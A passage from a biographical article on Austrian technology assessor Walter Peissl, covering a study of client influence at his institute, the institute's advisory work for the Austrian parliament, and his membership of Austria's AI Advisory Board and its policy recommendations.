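An institute funded partly by commissions has an obvious reason to please its clients. In *"Whose bread I eat, his song I sing"?* (2019), Karen Kastenhofer, Leo Capari, Daniela Fuchs and Peissl examined whether their institute did this. They took three roles for a policy adviser from the American textbook authors David Weimer and Aidan Vining. An "objective technician" puts the analysis first, an "issue advocate" pursues a cause, and a "client's advocate" is loyal to whoever commissioned the work. When the evidence is inconclusive, a client's advocate may stress what is possible over what is most likely, if that suits the client.

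The four researchers compiled a database of all 193 projects from 1987 to April 2017. It shows how much of the work began with a funder:

| Type of project | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by a client, such as a ministry or parliament | 90 | 46% |
| Funded through a research programme with set themes | 58 | 30% |
| Chosen and paid for by the institute | 30 | 16% |
| Funded through an open grant application | 15 | 8% |

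Outside money made up about 35% of the institute's research funding at the time. Almost half of this outside money came from Austrian ministries and nearly a third from the European Commission. The institute accepts no private clients and publishes all its project reports, so a ministry cannot suppress a result it dislikes.

The team also interviewed researchers, clients and partners about four long-running lines of work. The interviewees reported hardly any conflicts between a client's wishes and the researchers' judgement, and the team concluded that client advocacy was "rather limited". One client valued the institute because it was hard to find anyone in Europe who had looked at the subject from a non-commercial point of view.

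The four researchers acknowledge that an absence of conflict can also mean that everyone already agrees. The institute and its clients may choose each other because they share values, or each may allow for the other's views in advance. The case studies also covered partnerships that had lasted through several projects, so they would not have included a client who had fallen out with the institute. The researchers were studying their own employer, and some of their interviewees were colleagues or paying clients. The study gives good evidence on who paid for what, but much weaker evidence on whether payment changed any conclusions.

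They found more room for influence in the choice of subjects. Most commissions on the environment came from the environment ministry, for instance, while the ministry responsible for technology most often asked for foresight. The institute's themes stayed fairly constant over three decades, which suggests that it often proposed a subject and then found a client. For privacy, the client was as often the European Commission as the Chamber of Labour, which represents Austrian employees.

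The team worried more about the European research programmes. A ministry is one of several possible clients, but an institute that wants money from a European programme has to accept the programme's overall aims, which in Horizon 2020 included economic competitiveness. It often has to take on industrial partners too. Even a critical study can then add to the hype around a technology, because the decision to assess it suggests that it will be important. The four researchers left open how an institute should choose its clients and how close to them it should get.

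### Edited books and teaching

*Technikfolgenabschätzung in der österreichischen Praxis* ("Technology Assessment in Austrian Practice"; Nentwich and Peissl, 2005), the first of Peissl's main edited books, honours Tichy and collects contributions on the practice of technology assessment in Austria. The editors' own chapter, *Zwanzig Jahre Technikfolgenabschätzung in Österreich* ("Twenty Years of Technology Assessment in Austria"; Peissl and Nentwich, 2005), covers the period since the first working group of 1985. The volume on surveillance followed in 2017.

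Peissl edited *Technology Assessment in a Globalized World: Facing the Challenges of Transnational Technology Governance* (2023) with Leonhard Hennen, Julia Hahn and three others. Its central question is how technology assessment can deal with technologies that cross borders when most technology assessment institutions advise a single parliament or government. Peissl and Barland had raised a European version of this question in 2015. It is harder to answer globally because countries differ in their laws and in what they need to know. In his farewell interview, Peissl gave the example of artificial intelligence, which he said matters everywhere, although researchers in the Global South work differently and face different problems.

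His teaching is less well documented. According to the contributor note in the 2017 book, he had lectured at various Austrian universities since 1992, but the note names no university or course. The only specific teaching on record is two guest lectures. He gave one in May 2001 at the Institute for Advanced Studies on Science, Technology and Society in Graz, and the other over Skype in April 2020 for the University of Graz. His published profiles mention no professorship and no editorship of a journal or book series.

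## Advice to the Austrian parliament and government, from genetic engineering to AI

Austria's technology assessors followed the model of an office of the US Congress, but their own parliament gave them very little work for most of Peissl's career. Nentwich and Fuchs count two projects for parliament between 1989 and 1992, then none for more than twenty years.

The first request came in spring 1990 from the Petitions Committee of the National Council, the lower house. Opponents of a planned 380-kilovolt power line from Kaprun to Zell am Ziller had submitted a petition, and the committee wanted to know whether their objections had scientific support. The TAU examined energy policy, technical alternatives and the effects of magnetic fields on people. It found no obstacle to building the line, given the energy policy of the time, but suggested that politicians also address more fundamental questions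 about energy.

The second project was much more ambitious. In 1991, after tough negotiations, the National Council agreed to hold a parliamentary enquiry commission on genetic engineering. Members of parliament and experts would debate the subject in depth for three months before parliament passed a law. The German Bundestag already used such commissions, but this was Austria's first and, according to Peissl, still its only one as of 2024.

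Gunther Tichy, the TAU's director, wanted the unit to serve as the commission's "technology assessment secretariat". He and Heinz Fischer, the former science minister who had admired the American office and was now president of the National Council, disagreed about how the commission should work. Tichy thought that Fischer was planning little more than a subcommittee that would hear experts and agree on a report, and that aiming for agreement would keep members from working through the questions that cut across disciplines. Tichy's plan required busy politicians to give their time continuously and might have meant changing the parliament's rules of procedure, but he considered it indispensable for strengthening parliament against the administration.

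The unit ended up with a smaller role. It observed the debate, presented the various arguments and wrote an overall assessment on its own responsibility. Meanwhile, the health ministry was drafting its own law on genetic engineering and published an advanced draft shortly before the commission's final report. Parliament and the administration fell out over this, so Tichy's worry about the balance of power between them was evidently justified.

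Peissl remembers the commission more warmly. In his farewell interview with the ITA, he said that members of all five parliamentary groups took part, "which was unheard of and still is rare". The number was probably four. The most active members came from four parties, and one of these members later moved to a fifth, the Liberal Forum, which was founded only in 1993.

### The way back into parliament

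The commission recommended funding further technology assessment and setting up a working group to propose how the National Council should organise it. But in the 1994 election, all the members who had actively supported the idea lost their seats. For about a decade afterwards, the institute under Tichy made no systematic effort to win over parliament, although its researchers occasionally spoke at hearings.

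Nentwich tried again from 2007. The institute offered members tailored information on finished projects and "TA breakfasts" on current questions of technology policy. In 2008 Michaela Sburny, a Green who chaired the research committee, arranged a parliamentary enquiry with the head of the German parliament's technology assessment office. Another election then set the effort back. In 2013 the institute began publishing short policy briefs aimed mainly at parliament and became a full member of EPTA.

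In autumn 2014 the parliament's director commissioned a feasibility study from the institute and the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), a larger, more technical research organisation. They also carried out a pilot project on Industry 4.0, the use of networked machines in manufacturing, and proposed a permanent arrangement. The parliament then put the work out to international tender. The same two institutes had a clear head start because they had helped to design the service, and they won a three-year framework contract that began in 2017.

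Peissl called this "an arrival after a three-decade-long process" that had required "staying power and a lot of patience". He credited Nentwich, who had done years of preparatory work before the contract. Nentwich's own history, written with Fuchs, supports this, but it also suggests that patience alone could not have been enough. Two elections undid years of lobbying, and the institute needed allies who would still be in parliament when it was time to spend money.

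### How the monitoring reports work

Under the contract, the two institutes looked for new technical developments, and related social changes, that might concern the Austrian parliament. Every six months they added new topics and updated old ones. The parliament put the results on its website, with a separate paper for each topic. It could also order a short study of one issue in more depth, or an information event for its members. The parliament was paying for something close to the monitoring that Peissl had recommended in his 2001 Graz lecture as a way to choose the right moment for an assessment.

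The November 2022 edition reviewed the previous five and a half years because this phase of the work was ending. In *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* ("Foresight and Technology Assessment"), Nentwich, Weber and colleagues (2022) sorted all 140 topics into eight groups based on the parliament's areas of work and mapped the links between them. Peissl was one of 16 authors, six from the ITA and ten from the AIT.

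The topics vary widely. Those under parliament and democracy include deep fakes, the targeting of political messages at small groups of voters, and Chile's attempt to protect brain data in its constitution. They also include how to preserve anonymity, described as an essential basis of democracy, as more of life moves online. The finance topics include a digital euro and Austria's more than 40 time banks and exchange circles, in which people pay for services with hours of their own work.

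In its passage on health, the report accepts that AI systems could make some diagnoses more accurately than experienced doctors, and that staff and patients would benefit. It warns, however, that if legislators wait too long, companies with mainly commercial interests may settle the open questions in practice before any law does. It also describes the collection of individual health data as an almost unmanageable data protection problem. These subjects are close to Peissl's research, but he did not necessarily write the passages about them.

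A member of parliament could learn from these reports that an issue was coming and roughly what was at stake, but would usually need a further study before voting. That is a reasonable compromise for covering 140 topics. An institute can count its topics and papers, but it is much harder to tell whether members used the reports, because a member who asks a better question in committee seldom says where it came from.

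The ITA won the next tender without the AIT, according to Peissl. By then he had also written a more general chapter on the subject, "Parlamentarische TA" ("Parliamentary TA"), with Reinhard Grünwald of the German parliament's technology assessment office. It appeared in 2021 in a technology assessment handbook for researchers and practitioners.

### The AI Advisory Board

Peissl's last public role was on Austria's first AI Advisory Board, which advises the government. Florian Tursky, the state secretary for digitalisation, appointed him and, on 12 December 2023, presented the board at the finance ministry, together with plans for an AI service centre. The ITA announced the appointment two days later in *Walter Peissl member of Austria's first Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board* (2023).

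The board did not yet have a legal basis. RTR (2023), the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator that was to host both bodies, listed Peissl as a member on 14 December but noted that the legislation for the service centre was still pending. The National Council debated and passed the bill on 31 January 2024, according to the Nationalrat's *Neue Servicestelle für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) ("New Service Centre for Artificial Intelligence"). The resulting section 20c of the KommAustria Act, the law on the Austrian media authority, took effect retroactively from 1 January. The board held its constituent meeting in February, according to the Austrian court of audit's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (Rechnungshof, 2025) ("Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Administration").

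This sequence helps to explain why Nentwich wrote in June 2024, six months after the presentation, that Peissl "has just been appointed". The board had existed in law for less than five months, and officials were still finalising its rules of procedure that spring. Under the act, the chancellor and the finance minister appoint the members, so Tursky's choice in December presumably still needed a formal appointment.

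The text of the act, in Jusline's *§ 20c KOG Künstliche Intelligenz*, provides for eleven members with excellent knowledge of ethics, research, economics, law or technology. The chancellor appoints three and the finance minister eight, for four years. They receive their expenses but no fee. The board has four tasks:

- to inform and advise the regulator and the members of the government who deal with AI, on ethical and social as well as technical developments;
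- to follow the development of AI inside and outside the EU and assess what it means for Austria;
- to help the government and the regulator decide which questions matter most;
- to advise the government on its AI strategy, including goals, priorities and measures.

The board may adopt recommendations, but section 20c does not require the government to follow them or reply to them. Formally, this is the separation between research and politics that Ernest Braun wanted in the 1980s.

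Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence. From a Human Perspective*, a government web page, names the members and where they came from:

| Member | Affiliation |
|---|---|
| Horst Bischof (chair) | Graz University of Technology |
| Jeannette Gorzala (deputy chair) | AI Austria, a think tank |
| Erich Albrechtowitz | Federal Chancellery |
| Markus Fallenböck | University of Graz |
| Nikolaus Forgó | University of Vienna |
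| Sabine Köszegi | TU Wien |
| Verena Krawarik | Austria Presse Agentur, the news agency |
| Bernhard Moser | Austrian Society for Artificial Intelligence (ASAI) |
| Clara Neppel | IEEE Technology Centre |
| Walter Peissl | Austrian Academy of Sciences |
| Carina Zehetmaier | Women in AI |

The government's list gives eight names in alphabetical order, including Peissl's, and then starts the alphabet again with Albrechtowitz, Gorzala and Krawarik. That matches the split in the act, so Peissl was probably one of the finance minister's choices. None of the eleven came from a consumer organisation or a trade union, though Peissl, who had started out in consumer protection, may have come closest to representing consumers. Albrechtowitz came from the Chancellery, which is part of the government the board advises.

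Austria already had many groups working on AI. The Rechnungshof listed seven important ones, including the board, the service centre, AI Austria and ASAI, and criticised the lack of overall coordination at federal level. The government's 2021 AI strategy contained 64 measures but did not clearly assign each one to a ministry. The climate ministry replied that AI touches too many policy areas for centralised control to make sense. The auditors answered that they wanted ministries to share information and coordinate their funding, and had not asked for central control. A new board could help with priorities, but it had no power over the ministries that would have to act on them.

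### What the board recommended

The clearest public statement by the board (Beirat für Künstliche Intelligenz) is the two-page *Empfehlung für die Schaffung von Rahmenbedingungen zur optimalen Entwicklung und Nutzung* (2024). The board issued it on 7 October 2024 jointly with FORWIT, the national council for research, science, innovation and technology. An election had just taken place, and they addressed the document to the next government. Bischof signed for the board and Thomas Henzinger for FORWIT.

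Its seven points began with a complete revision of the AI strategy, which predated the boom in large language models, followed by an implementation plan agreed with every ministry. The two bodies also asked for a state secretariat for digitalisation with enough staff to coordinate AI policy, and for an independent national centre to train people and provide computing power. They wanted Austria to join all European AI initiatives and to persuade global AI companies to open research centres there, as Zurich and Munich had done. The last point concerned public trust, the diversity of the media and people's ability to judge what they read.

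The remaining recommendation is closest to Peissl's field. The two bodies wanted to open up data for training AI while protecting privacy, and they named differential privacy as one technique. With this technique, a hospital might add a small random amount to its count of patients with a disease before publishing it. If the hospital sets the level of randomness properly, nobody can tell with confidence from the published figure whether a particular patient is in the data. More randomness protects patients better but makes the figures less useful, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

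The document can't be taken as Peissl's own view, since he was one of eleven members of one of the two bodies. It emphasizes opportunities, with risks to be "addressed accordingly". Its aim of attracting global AI companies is also in some tension with what he had said that summer about the influence of large American technology firms.

The revision of the strategy has been slow. On 19 November 2026 Alexander Pröll, the state secretary now responsible for digitalisation, presented an AI agenda with 15 fields of action and invited public comment. According to APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026) ("Tipping Point"), Pröll aims to have a coordinated national strategy in the first half of 2027, more than two years after the joint recommendation. Experts helped decide on the 15 fields, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the board was involved.

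Judging by the dates, Peissl probably still sits on the board. The government's list of members dates from the second half of 2024, after his retirement. The board still existed in October 2025, when *Der AI Act* ("The AI Act"; Schreiber, 2025) described the service centre's support for it. A four-year term that started in early 2024 would last until early 2028, unless he has resigned or the government has replaced him.

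### AI, large companies and neutral advice

Peissl has said fairly little about AI in public. When he joined the board, he pointed out that his institute had studied the subject for over a decade and that "AI is more than just ChatGPT, it affects us all". At the time, the institute was studying AI in the workplace and automated decisions in the welfare system. People almost always know when they are using a chatbot, but they may not know that an automated system is assessing them.

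He also wanted the new service centre to be "a low-threshold contact point for citizens and consumers". This was a useful request, because the plans concentrated on legal certainty and opportunities for companies. The regulator partly did what he hoped. Struber and Steinmaurer (2024), in *KI-Servicestelle* ("AI Service Centre"), still described good conditions for Austrian business and media as the central goal, but they also planned an event on AI and consumers for the third quarter of that year. The auditors' account of the centre's work programme includes citizens alongside companies and organisations. It is not known whether Peissl influenced this.

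In 2024 Peissl told the ITA that five large American technology companies influence many countries through the tools they provide, which produce "a certain global behavior". The 2022 monitoring report he co-wrote with Nentwich and colleagues had called it increasingly urgent to deal with global online monopolies and mentioned decentralised European platforms as a possible alternative.

Peissl made the remark about the companies while discussing whether researchers can say such things and remain neutral. He said the institute had always been factual and never activist. But he also agreed that a sense of justice was the main motivation for his life's work, and said that capitalism promotes inequality. A minister who disagreed might reasonably wonder whether Peissl's advice would be impartial.

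He answered that researchers can study the causes of inequality like anything else. If we regard all people as equal and still find differences between them, we have to investigate where those differences come from. He thought they often came from competing interests and the way economic systems are designed. For the values behind the advice, he pointed to Austria's constitution and fundamental rights, along with what scientists know about sustainability and climate change. On this view, an adviser who defends privacy is applying a right the country has already adopted.

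I think this answer is only partly successful.

A politically uncomfortable finding can still be scientific, but "capitalism promotes inequality" is a very broad claim to call proven. Market economies differ greatly in how much they tax and redistribute, and inequality rose within many rich countries in the same decades that market reforms helped China and India catch up with them. The claim needs a specific measure of inequality and something to compare capitalism with.

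The appeal to the constitution is stronger because it gives advisers a source of values other than their own preferences. It helps less when rights conflict, as privacy and personal safety can. The constitution protects both, and research cannot establish how many cameras a railway station should have. Peissl's own position seems to require advisers to say so and leave that choice to politicians.

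Nentwich praised Peissl for a critical approach "without partisanship", but Nentwich was sympathetic to him. The 1990 power line opinion is better evidence that the institute as a whole was impartial, although there is no evidence that Peissl helped write it. The unit told parliament that the line could go ahead, whereas an activist group would probably have sided with the petitioners.
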